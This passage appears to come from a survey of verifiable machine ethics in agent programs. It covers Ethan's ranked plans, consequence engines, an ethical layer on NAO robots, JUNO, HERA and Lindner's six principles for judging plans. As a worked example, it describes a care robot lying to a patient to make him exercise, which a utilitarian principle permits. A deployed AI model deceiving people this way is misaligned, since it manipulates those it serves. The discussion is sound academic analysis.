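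The result depends on which concerns the policy includes, as well as how it ranks them. In Dennis and Fisher's account of the landing check, the policy contains only the four formal concerns, and landing on a road and landing near power lines both count as damage to property, so the two plans tie. The longer list from 2013 separates infrastructure from other objects on the ground, which favours the road.

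### Where the annotations come from

Ethan's choices depend on the annotations. Instead of building a planner that could produce them, the team wrote a separate "pseudo-planner" for each scenario, with the plans and their violations already filled in. The tests therefore don't show whether a real planner could find the left turn in time or detect the worker on the right. The agent accepts the plans and annotations it receives without checking them. The 2016 paper's abstract accordingly limits its claim to the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

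In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) examine this difficulty in Ethan and several other systems. They conclude that the case studies either obtained morally relevant information by very simple means or had an "oracle" supply it. They also doubt that a single method could supply all the information an agent needs. For example, a simulation can predict a collision but is not much use for detecting a threat to someone's free will.

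Dennis and Fisher propose that the autonomous system send its options to an ethical arbiter, a program that makes the final choice. Several evidential reasoners each assess the options for one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy, and pass their findings to the arbiter in logical or numerical form. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that this architecture solves none of the challenges they describe. It does make clear which component is responsible when the aircraft fails to detect the worker, but engineers still have to build a component that can detect workers.

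They list other practical requirements, including speed and what they call proactivity, the ability to suggest a different course of action as well as veto or rank those available. Ethan is partly proactive, because the agent can ask for new plans, but it does so only when it has none left to try, not because the ones it has are bad. It also treats its ordinary recipes as ethical. In the intruder scenario, it turns right without checking whether something might be in the way, because nobody annotated that recipe.

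### Severity, likelihood and missing ranks

The plan order depends on whether a plan violates a concern, but not on how badly. Hitting one person and hitting fifty both count as one violation of "do not collide with people". The order also doesn't account for probability. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) includes Ethan among the approaches that assume actions have certain outcomes. The annotations can refer to risks, but a tiny risk counts as much as a near certainty. Under the runway policy, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a manned aircraft ranks as worse than one that is sure to hit the worker.

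GenEth, another system that Dennis and Fisher discuss, does consider degrees. It scores each option on every ethical feature and compares the differences, so a small loss of safety may be acceptable for a large gain in privacy. GenEth learns these trade-offs from the judgements of professional ethicists. The learned rules can be hard to check. For a care robot with six possible actions, the rule divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions, and Dennis and Fisher cite this as a fairly simple case that already leaves room for error. They also resist general methods for optimising several objectives at once, because such methods make decisions harder to explain and verify.

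They suggest that evidential reasoners could report how certain and severe a harm is, and how many people it affects. Ethan's order could not use those numbers directly. A designer could split "hits people" into several concerns, such as "probably hits many people" and "might hit one person", but would then have to rank each one against everything else in the policy.

Sometimes the ranks needed to compare two outcomes may be missing. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the aircraft is always in exactly one context and that its designers know all the contexts in advance. If two contexts overlap, each has its own policy. Suppose one policy gives outcome A rank 1, the least serious, and outcome B rank 2, while the other gives A rank 1 and outcome C rank 2. Neither policy compares B with C, and their shared rank doesn't mean they are equally bad, because it comes from two separate lists. The team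 wrote that the plan order would need to be extended to deal with this problem.

For contexts that the designers did not foresee, the team proposed representing the context itself as a software agent. On entering an unfamiliar setting, the aircraft would send this agent its formal concerns, but not its ranking, and receive a list of the outcomes that would breach those concerns there. This requires the aircraft and the agent to understand the formal concerns in the same way, and the team left it for future work.

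Even a complete ranking can produce ties. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, compare actions as Ethan does, counting violations from the highest priority down. Their program reports a tie so that a person can decide. They argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would suggest more ethical certainty than there is. This is sensible when there is time to ask, but an aircraft without brakes needs a way to break the tie. Drechsler and Plump also accept that a fixed ranking of everything may be too rigid.

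### Duties or consequences?

Dennis and Slavkovik write that Ethan's ethics derive from Ross's *prima facie* duties, which would make it deontological. Lindner and colleagues instead classify the approach as consequentialist because it judges plans by what they ultimately bring about, though they see a deontological flavour in the ranked principles.

The definitions mostly support Lindner and colleagues. Each entry in a policy names an outcome. Under the 2016 definition, the agent considers it unethical to "allow or cause" a breach, so allowing harm is as bad as causing it. On the runway, going straight on counts as a full violation even though the aircraft would not be changing course. Lindner and colleagues also point out that the method does not distinguish harm that is a means to the agent's goal from harm that is a side effect. An aircraft that used a parked van to stop itself would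 receive the same annotation as one that hit the van while steering for the grass.

Some of the concerns fit this reading less well. Breaking the rule that requires a right turn counts against a plan even if nobody is hurt, as a breach of duty would. The strict ranking also departs from utilitarianism, which would allow enough small harms to outweigh a large one. It is not quite Ross's view either, because he left conflicts between duties to judgement in each case, while Ethan's designers settle them in advance for each context.

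Dennis and colleagues compare their concerns with contrary-to-duty obligations, which tell an agent what to do once it has neglected another duty. Those obligations apply only after that breach, whereas all of Ethan's concerns apply at once.

The plan order depends only on label counts, so it would work equally well if some labels described wrongful acts or intentions. A designer could add the concern "do not use a person as a means", but the planner would then have to distinguish harms that serve the plan's goal from side effects. An annotated list of outcomes does not contain that information.

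## BDI programs that predict and judge actions, 2015 to 2024

An Ethan agent chooses between plans whose likely harms someone else has already listed, whereas a consequence engine works out the harms itself. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each available action, scores the outcome for everyone affected, and removes the worse options. The robot then chooses among the remaining actions by ordinary criteria, such as distance to its goal.

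Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built such an engine in 2014 for e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. One e-puck had to reach a target while avoiding a hole. Other e-pucks stood in for people and headed for the hole. The first robot could help them only by driving towards them so that their built-in collision avoidance turned them aside.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) propose scoring outcomes as 0 if a person or robot stays safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If people are equally safe whatever the robot does, it keeps its normal safe actions. Otherwise it keeps only the actions with the least bad outcome for people, even if that means bumping into someone.

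With one "person" to protect, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The outcome depended on noise, which of them moved first, and whether the robot had time to reach both.

The program that ran on the e-pucks gave each action a single score instead of using this if-then rule. The score was a weighted sum of the action's closeness to the goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to people and the distance to them. Whether the sum always puts people first depends on the weights, and no number of trials can show that it does so in every situation.

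### A version for the model checker

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine as a small program with two rules. One rule calls the simulation for every available action and records the outcomes. The other works through a list of the kinds of actor involved, with people ahead of robots. Let S(h, a) be the total severity of the outcomes for actors of kind h if the robot takes action a. From a set A of actions, the engine keeps

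keep(h, A) = {a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, b) for every b in A}.

The engine applies this filter for people first, and then for robots to the actions that remain. Suppose one action causes a collision with a person (4) and leaves the robot unharmed, while another leaves the person safe and sends the robot into the hole (10). Adding the harms to person and robot would favour the collision, but the engine first compares the harms to the person, 4 and 0, and so sacrifices the robot. Dennis and colleagues admit that this is too rigid. It might be acceptable for a robot to move too close to someone to avoid being destroyed, but their language cannot express this exception.

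Verifying the engine together with its surroundings required a world with finitely many states, so the team used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The team instead proved the weaker property that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this person has fallen in.

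They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. One person never fell into the hole, and the other fell with a probability of 0.71875. The grid is too crude for this figure to predict real rescue rates, but the result reveals a weakness of the method. The simulation registered danger only after a person had taken a step, so the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second person. The engine simulates one action at a time, so it cannot detect that a harmless move now will leave only bad options later.

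Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine independently of any particular environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. This produced 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine selected an action that put a person in the hole only if every other action did too. It selected an action that put the robot in the hole only if every alternative did the same or harmed a person. These results hold in any environment, provided the simulation's predictions are correct.

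### An ethical layer on a walking robot

The team verified a new program, not the code on the e-pucks. It is hard to extract a reliable model from robot code when the ethical reasoning is mixed in with the rest of the code. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues addressed this problem with BDIPython, a library for writing BDI rules in Python, a language that roboticists already use widely. A translator automatically converts those rules into a form that the model checker AJPF accepts.

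Their ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks, such as walking to a certain object, and the part that moves the legs. About once a second, it goes through these steps:

1. A simulation module predicts where each proposed task would leave the robot and the person.
2. If every proposed task would let the person come too close to danger, the decision module asks a planner module for alternatives.
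3. The planner module projects the person's path and proposes three points on it: the earliest one the robot can reach in time, and two further along. The simulation module tests these as well.
4. The decision module compares all the tasks and passes on the best.

The layer can therefore act to prevent harm, whereas Arkin's governor could only stop the robot from causing it. An earlier controller from the same line of work treated every square of a small arena as an option, which would be impractical in most real settings. Simulating three well-chosen points is much faster, but Bremner and colleagues concede that their method of choosing them does not generalise, so a different kind of danger would need another method.

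Asimov's laws served as a test code, with no claim that they are a good one. The decision module first compares how far each task keeps the person from danger. If two tasks tie, it compares how close they bring the robot to an objective the person has ordered it to reach and, if they still tie, how far they keep the robot from danger. Tasks count as tied if both meet a set threshold. With a danger threshold of 1.5 metres, for instance, keeping the person 2 metres away is as good as 3. Without thresholds, a trivial gain in safety would override any order, and small sensor errors could change the robot's choice.

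Two extra rules break ties. If the person is far from danger, the robot prefers the meeting point where it would arrive earliest relative to the person, to leave a margin for error. If the person is close to danger, the robot prefers the shortest walk, because it might fall on the way.

The team tested the layer with two NAO humanoid robots, one of which played the person, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Object A counted as dangerous and object B as safe. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the robot playing the person.

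| Test | The "person" | The ethical robot's objective | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, its own goal | Walked to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, on the person's orders | Walked to A |
| Rescue | Walked towards A | B, its own goal | Intercepted the person, then walked to B |
| Rescue against orders | Walked towards A | A, on the person's orders | Intercepted the person, then walked to A |
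| Rescue with the extra rules | Walked towards A | B, its own goal | Intercepted the person nearer to A, then walked to B |

In each test, the robot followed the intended order of priorities. Bremner and colleagues describe a single trial per test, which they call representative of several, and give no success rates. The trials showed that the method tolerates some error. In the plain rescue, the simulation misjudged walking times, so the robot approached from the side instead of meeting the person on the path. It still corrected its course often enough to reach the person. With the extra rules, the robot had time to reach the path.

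The "person" also behaved just as the simulation predicted. It walked in a straight line to an object and stopped when the robot came within half a metre. The robot then no longer believed the "person" was in danger and went on to its own destination. A human being might step around the robot, or wait for it to leave and then walk on towards A.

### What the team proved about the robot

In the proofs, the team checked one property of the decision module for each of Asimov's laws, and the model checker supplied every possible result of comparing two tasks on each measure. For the third law, the property is that the robot chooses a task that is more dangerous to itself than another only if the other task would leave it further from the objective it was ordered to reach or leave the person closer to danger.

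With two tasks to choose from, each check took less than a minute and explored 1,192 states. With three, the team gave up after a week. They then excluded inconsistent comparisons, such as task 1 ranking above task 2, task 2 above task 3, and task 3 above task 1. Each check then took 64 to 76 hours and explored about 1.7 million states.

In the excluded cases, the comparisons form a cycle, so no task is best and the program selects none. The team assumed that cycles never occur, which also let them prove that the program eventually selects a task. They support this assumption with informal arguments that comparisons of real distances cannot form a cycle, and suggest that a separate monitor could watch for violations while the robot is running.

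The largest check covered three tasks, but in the rescue trials the robot compared five: walking to A, walking to B, and three points of interception. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner module adds three tasks, but the controller's own two remain in the comparison. The program compares tasks in pairs, so the result may well extend to five, though the model checker did not establish this. Given how much the check grew from two tasks to three, a direct check of five looks out of reach for this method.

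The proofs also take the simulated distances as given and, as with Ethan, cover the agent's decisions but not their effects. If the cameras get the person's location wrong or the planner module suggests a useless meeting point, the decision module can satisfy every property while the person walks into danger. Because the model checker worked on a translation of the Python rules, Bremner and colleagues recommend developing one that works on Python directly.

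The layer has an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to help investigate errors that the proofs don't cover. It logs the positions of the robot and the person, the tasks and their scores, the agent's beliefs, and the rule and comparisons behind each choice. The team used these logs to reconstruct the decisions in their trials. After an accident, an investigator could use them to check whether a prediction or a priority was at fault.

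### Values, moral rules and ranked principles

The robots described so far base their ethics on one fixed order of comparison. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) wanted agents that could also evaluate each other, which requires an agent to represent ethics other than its own. They separate a theory of the good, which classifies conduct as morally good or bad, from a theory of the right, which determines what is acceptable given desires and circumstances as well. For example, stealing may be bad, but some philosophers find it acceptable for a starving orphan to steal an apple.

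Their judgement process has four stages:

1. *Awareness.* The agent forms beliefs about the situation and updates its desires.
2. *Evaluation.* It works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which are possible.
3. *Goodness.* It looks up the values that each action supports in this situation. Giving to a poor person, for example, supports generosity. It then applies moral rules, such as "being generous is good" or "killing a human is immoral", to find the moral actions.
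4. *Rightness.* It tests each action against several ethical principles, which take account of whether the action is possible, desired and moral. A ranking of the principles then selects the right action.

*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), a report from the French research project eThicAa, contains a worked example similar to a case the philosopher Benjamin Constant used against Immanuel Kant. Agent A is hiding in B's house from C, who intends to kill A. C asks B where A is and threatens to kill B if B refuses to cooperate. B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and desires to avoid trouble with C. B can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

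B knows three principles. P1 allows any possible action that a desire or a moral rule supports. P2 rules out any action that a moral rule forbids. P3 is the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a harmful side effect only if, among other conditions, the harm is not the means to the good effect and there is a sufficiently serious reason for allowing it. The report gives these results:

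| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Lie | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Refuse to answer | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

B ranks P3 highest, then P2, then P1. P3 eliminates lying but leaves telling the truth and refusing to answer tied, so B goes on to P2. Only refusing satisfies P2, so B refuses. Without this tie-breaking rule, both actions would count as right, and B would face what Cointe and colleagues call a dilemma.

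Boissier and colleagues supply the entries in the table without deriving them. One entry says that telling a killer where to find the victim satisfies the doctrine of double effect, which seems hard to justify unless the threat to B's own life is a serious enough reason. Changing that entry wouldn't change the outcome, because refusing is the only action that satisfies all three principles. In a closer case, though, the decision would depend on how a programmer had turned a disputed doctrine into a yes-or-no test.

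### Judging another agent

The main character in the project's program is Robin Hood. Robin believes that Paul is poor, and that Prince John and Peter are rich. He wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich, and he has a moral rule for generosity to the poor. Under his highest principle, the right action is one that is possible, desired and moral, but no action meets all three conditions. Under his second, it is one that is possible and moral, though not desired, and has no immoral consequences. Only giving to Paul qualifies, so that is the right action. If nobody were poor, Robin would use his third principle, under which possible and desired actions with no immoral consequences are right. Courting Marian and robbing Prince John would then be equally right, because Robin has no rule against stealing from the rich.

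Robin learns that Little John has given money to Peter. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three ways in which Robin can judge this:

- In a *blind* judgement, Robin uses only his own beliefs and ethics. Giving to Peter is not among his right actions, so he judges Little John unethical.
- In a *partially informed* judgement, Robin substitutes some of Little John's information for his own. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. With those beliefs, Robin's own ethics recommend giving to Peter, and he judges Little John ethical.
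- In a *fully informed* judgement, Robin substitutes all of Little John's beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles, and checks whether Little John acted as they require.

An agent can also judge another using only the other's moral rules, as a patient might judge a doctor by the medical code. The fully informed version tests only consistency, so an agent whose rules favour cheating would pass by cheating. The partially informed version can distinguish an honest mistake from bad principles, but only if the judge knows what the other agent actually believed. Cointe and colleagues leave open how agents would exchange such information. If agents reported their own beliefs, one could avoid blame by misreporting them.

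*Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* has agents use such judgements to form an image of one another's ethical behaviour and choose partners on that basis. The Robin Hood program is written in answer set programming, with the beliefs typed in by hand. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier also built the judgement process into BDI agents that trade financial assets according to their stakeholders' moral preferences. The 2016 process considers single actions over the short term and has no degrees of rightness, so it cannot distinguish a slightly wrong trade from a very wrong one.

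### Separate reasoners and changing contexts

Most of these systems were one-off designs, but *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI* (Cardoso et al., 2021) offered a general framework, written in the BDI language Jason. The framework follows the arbiter design that Dennis and Fisher proposed in 2018 and has three kinds of agent: evidential reasoners, an arbiter and an execution agent. A diagram in Dennis's slides shows four reasoners, for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness, all connected to one arbiter. This division makes it easier to add a concern, since a designer can write a new reasoner without changing the others, but someone still has to decide how the arbiter should weigh dignity against safety.

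That weighting may need to change with the circumstances. Ethan had a separate ranking for each phase of flight, but its designers did not explain in general how an agent should switch between rankings. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues give each context a guard formula, such as `night`, and an update. When the guard is true, the update changes the agent's ethical encoding, the values or rules its ethical theory uses.

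Their simplest example is a home that switches off lights to save energy. Darkness saves electricity, which is worth +1 at any time. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep. If a light is on, the agent adds up the values that would result from switching it off, and does so if the total is above zero:

- By day, people can see without the light, so the total is +1 and the agent switches it off.
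- In the evening, the total is 1 − 10 = −9, and the agent leaves it on.
- At night, the total is 1 + 0 = +1, and the agent switches it off.

The team built this mechanism into an agent called JUNO. In each cycle, JUNO updates its beliefs, resets its encoding to a default, and applies the update for every context whose guard is true. It then passes the result to HERA, a library of ethical principles, which returns the permissible actions. If two contexts can occur together, their updates cannot assign different values to the same thing. Designers therefore have to settle conflicts between contexts in advance, and the team left a method for handling them to future work.

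In a larger case study, JUNO ran a smart home with a games console that kept noisy children quiet. A utilitarian version switched the console on whenever a parent wanted to watch television or wrap presents. A version based on Kant's rule against using people merely as means switched it on only for wrapping presents, because the children would benefit from the presents. The Kantian rule can only exclude actions, and it did not rule out evacuating the house on a quiet evening. The team therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions that the Kantian one permitted.

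They then used model checking to prove that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The proof covers both versions and all combinations and sequences of contexts.

### Which properties to verify

Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a third version of the smart home, which followed the principle of double effect and did not evacuate people during a fire after dark. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. It needs to do both, because people can leave only if they can see. In the model, having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety is worth +10. Doing both totals +9, but the principle also forbids bringing about a good effect by means of a bad one. Since the lights have a negative value and people's safety depends on them, they are a bad means to a good end, and the home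 may not turn them on.

The reasoner had applied the principle correctly, but the JUNO team could not agree on how to repair the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards recording the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, so that the cost is no longer a step towards safety. The fire, the lights and the electricity bill are the same in both models, so whether the lights count as a forbidden means depends on where the modeller attaches the −1.

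Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that an explicit ethical model can need further verification even after its stakeholders, the people it affects, have confirmed that it represents their values. Some researchers hold that this confirmation is enough. Every line of the smart home model looks acceptable: electricity has a small cost, safety matters much more, and people need light to find the door. The problem appears only when the reasoner combines the lines, so translating the model into plain English would not help much. The developers themselves missed the problem. Stakeholders can confirm that they accept the premises, but few will be able to work out what follows in every situation.

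Developers also cannot verify that a system always does the right thing, because people disagree about what is right in many dilemmas. Dennis and Fisher propose two categories of property that do not require a universal answer. The first concerns whether the implementation always chooses the least unethical action according to its theory. The proofs about Asimov's laws are in this category, and they would have succeeded even if the laws were bad. The second concerns the rules themselves, which developers test in scenarios where they can identify the correct choice, such as a fire that requires evacuation. Dennis's 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, have a separate heading for sanity checks, such as legal constraints and overriding safety concerns.

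The smart home would have passed a test of its implementation but failed the fire scenario. However, scenarios cover only the cases that somebody thought of and described fully. The fire property is also incomplete, because a home that ordered everybody out every ten minutes would satisfy it. Developers would need a second property that forbids evacuation without good reason, and they would have to agree on what counts as a good reason.

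Asking people more thoroughly what they want might prevent some failures, but Dennis and Fisher point out that this is not always possible, because a system may learn its users' values after it has gone into service. They suggest that a system that stores these values as explicit rules could rerun the standard scenarios whenever the rules change and warn the user when a new preference appears to conflict with accepted ethics.

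## Judging whole plans by six ethical principles, 2017 to 2022

HERA, the library that supplied the smart home's ethical principles, evaluates one action at a time. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a situation by listing the available actions, their possible consequences, and equations that determine which consequences follow. A modeller gives each action and consequence a number for its moral value, and states what the agent intends by each action. HERA can then apply several principles to the same description, because its designers did not want to pick one correct theory. They argue that more people are likely to accept an action if several principles permit it, and that a robot can hesitate and ask someone if the principles conflict.

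In one of their examples, a care robot wants Mr Smith to exercise and falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), the belief motivates him, and exercise makes him healthy (+5). The utilitarian principle permits the lie because it leads to the highest total utility. The principle of double effect forbids it because the false belief is bad and Mr Smith would not have become healthy without it. HERA uses a "but-for" test here, in which one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

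Judging each action in a plan by its immediate effects can miss harm that comes later. Benninger gives the example of pulling a railway lever, which hurts nobody until a train arrives. Two actions can also cause harm together that neither would cause alone. In 2019, Lindner and colleagues therefore adapted HERA's approach to judge whole plans.

### Causes and means in earlier programs

To apply the principle of double effect, a program must determine whether a harm is a means to the good result or a side effect. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) object that the rules in an earlier program by Pereira and Saptawijaya specified in advance whether the killing in each case was intentional, so every new case needed new rules. Berreby and colleagues instead described the world without any ethics and added the moral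 rules separately.

Their program traces causes through chains of facts and events. A fact is a consequence of the event that brings it about, and an event is a consequence of the facts it required. They avoided the but-for test because it fails when there is a backup cause. For example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle while Billy stands by with a second rock. If Suzy hadn't thrown hers, Billy would have broken the bottle, so the breakage does not depend on Suzy's throw, yet she is clearly responsible for it.

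Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, proposed a test for identifying means within a plan. One effect is a means to another if some action in the plan has the first as a precondition and a later action produces the second. In a 2018 version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues gave a counterexample. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers later, so under the test Bob's desire is a means to Alice's tea. But Alice would still have got her tea if the announcement had left Bob uninterested. Lindner and colleagues concluded that a test for means has to compare the plan with what would otherwise have happened.

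### Outside events and moral values

Lindner and colleagues extend an ordinary planning task with conditional effects, which occur only in certain states, and outside events, which occur at fixed times without any action by the agent. If a plan ends before the last outside event, the program fills the remaining time with empty actions, so the final state includes harm that happens after the agent has stopped.

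They also add a function u, which gives every fact, and every action available to the agent, a positive, negative or zero moral value. The value of a state s is the sum

u(s) = Σ u(f)

over all facts f that hold in s. The values of actions are not part of this sum.

They test their definitions on two versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The planning task is:

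```
start:    man = alive, men = alive, tram = start, lever = right
goal:     men = alive
pull:     moves the lever to the other side
advance:  (outside event at times 1 and 2)
          if tram = start and lever = left,   tram := left
          if tram = start and lever = right,  tram := right
          if tram = left,                     man := dead
          if tram = right,                    men := dead
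values:   man alive +1, man dead -1
          men alive +5, men dead -5
          everything else 0
```

If the bystander pulls the lever at time 0, the trolley moves to the left track at time 1 and kills the man at time 2. The final state has a value of −1 + 5 = 4. If the bystander does nothing, the trolley kills the five, and the value is 1 − 5 = −4.

In the second version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge onto the track:

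```
start:    man = on_bridge, men = alive
goal:     men = alive
push:     requires man = on_bridge
          man := dead_on_track
advance:  (outside event at time 1)
          if man = on_bridge,  men := dead
values:   man on_bridge +1, man dead_on_track -1
          men alive +5, men dead -5
          push -1
```

Pushing the man again leads to a value of 4, and doing nothing leads to −4. These totals cannot explain why people in the studies that Berreby and colleagues cite tended to accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man.

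### Six tests for a plan

Let sₙ be the final state of a plan, and call a fact or action bad if its value is below zero. Lindner and colleagues define six principles, each of which permits a plan under the following condition:

- *Deontological:* none of the plan's actions is bad.
- *Utilitarian:* u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ that the agent could have reached.
- *Do-no-harm:* every bad fact in sₙ would still hold at the end if the agent skipped any of the plan's actions, in any combination.
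- *Asimovian:* every bad fact in sₙ would hold at the end whatever the agent did.
- *Do-no-instrumental-harm:* no bad fact in sₙ is a means to any part of the goal.
- *Double effect:* the plan passes the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes at least one good fact and no bad ones, and u(sₙ) > 0.

Like Asimov's first law, the Asimovian principle forbids harm through inaction as well as through action. Every plan that passes it also passes the do-no-harm test, because skipping some of the plan's actions was one of the agent's alternatives. The double-effect test uses the plan's goal to represent the agent's intentions, which a modeller had to list separately for HERA.

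To apply the do-no-harm test, the program replaces some of the plan's actions with empty ones and runs the rest, skipping any later action that can no longer be performed. Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would miss some harms. Suppose a plan cures an existing injury and then inflicts it again. The person would also be injured if the agent did nothing, so this comparison would find no harm. But if the agent skipped only the second action, the person would stay healthy, so the plan fails the test. Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` constraints would allow this plan, because they exempt harm that exists at the start.

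The test for means keeps the actions and deletes effects. A fact is a means to part of the goal if the plan achieves that part, but would not achieve it if the fact were missing from the effects of some of the actions or events that produce it. The result can depend on which of these occurrences the program deletes. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that makes an object visible by switching on a lamp and lighting a candle, each of which illuminates the room. If the program deletes the illumination from the lamp, the candle still makes the object visible, and vice versa. Deleting one occurrence at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that light is not a means to seeing the object, while deleting both gives the right answer.

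Always deleting every occurrence of an action causes a different mistake. Suppose a plan presses a toggle switch twice. The light ends up in the same state with both presses as with neither, so deleting both would suggest that the presses don't affect it, but deleting just one changes the result. The program therefore has to check every subset of occurrences.

### Verdicts on the two trolley cases

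The six principles give these verdicts:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Do nothing (lever) | Push the man | Do nothing (footbridge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
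| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Lindner and colleagues do not discuss doing nothing under the last two principles, but the verdicts follow from their definitions. Doing nothing fails to save the five, and a goal the agent does not achieve has no means, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits doing nothing. The principle of double effect forbids it because the final value is −4. HERA treats the same question as not applicable.

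The utilitarian principle requires acting in both cases, since acting has a utility of 4 and not acting has a utility of −4. Do-no-harm forbids acting in both, because the one man would have lived if the agent had not acted. The Asimovian principle forbids every option, because each leads to a death that the other would have prevented. Unlike an Ethan agent, an agent that follows this principle has no way to choose the least bad plan.

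Three principles permit pulling the lever and forbid pushing the man, but for different reasons. The deontological verdict depends entirely on the −1 that the modeller assigned to pushing. The do-no-instrumental-harm test derives the difference from the planning task. In the lever case, if the program deletes the man's death from the effects of the outside event, the trolley is still on the left track and the five survive, so the death is a side effect. On the footbridge, if the program deletes `man := dead_on_track`, the man is still on the bridge when the trolley arrives and the five die, so his death is a means to saving them.

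Double effect forbids pushing the man because the push is wrong in itself and because it uses his death as a means. A program can report both reasons to the user. Berreby and colleagues also find the push impermissible in their model, but only for the second reason, because they treat pushing as neutral in itself.

### The cost of checking a plan

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how hard it is to check whether a given plan is permissible. Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem takes polynomial time if the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. A problem is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial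 amount of memory, however long that takes.

The hardest problems in a class are called complete. If one of them could be solved in polynomial time, so could every problem in the class, which most computer scientists consider impossible for both co-NP and PSPACE. PSPACE includes all of co-NP, so PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as co-NP-complete ones.

| Principle | Cost of checking a given plan | What the program may have to examine |
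|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Polynomial time | Each action once |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | Every subset of the plan's actions |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | Every subset of an effect's occurrences |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | The same subsets, plus some quick checks |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | Every state the agent could have reached |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Everything the agent could have done |

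A plan fails the do-no-harm test if the agent could have avoided some bad fact by skipping a set of actions. Given such a set, a program can confirm the failure by running the shortened plan once, so deciding whether a plan passes is in co-NP. To show that finding the set can be hard, Lindner and colleagues translate into a plan the standard logic problem of whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a formula. The plan begins with one action per variable, which makes that variable true, so skipping an action leaves its variable false. They arrange the rest of the plan so that the agent could have avoided the harm exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A similar argument covers do-no-instrumental-harm, with deleted effects in place of skipped actions.

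For the utilitarian principle, checking a plan can be as hard as planning itself. Suppose we add two actions to any planning task. One immediately achieves a new fact g₁, and the other achieves a new fact g₂ but has the original goal as a precondition. The new goal is g₁, and g₁ and g₂ are each worth 1, while everything else is worth 0. The plan that achieves only g₁ has a final value of 1. It is impermissible if and only if the agent could also have achieved g₂, for a total of 2, which requires a plan for the original task. Judging this short plan therefore means determining whether the original task has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

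The Asimovian test has the same difficulty. For each bad fact in the final state, the program has to use a planner to check whether any sequence of actions would avoid it.

These results describe the worst case, and a plan of three actions has only eight subsets to check. Benninger experimented with longer plans in a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added a cat that the player can crush and a train that crashes if there is a crate on the track. In the hardest of four puzzles, an ordinary planner took a few milliseconds to find a five-action plan that reached the goal but killed the cat. The shortest do-no-harm plan that the modified planners found had 22 actions. Two of them found it in 12 to 14 minutes, and the other three had not finished after an hour.

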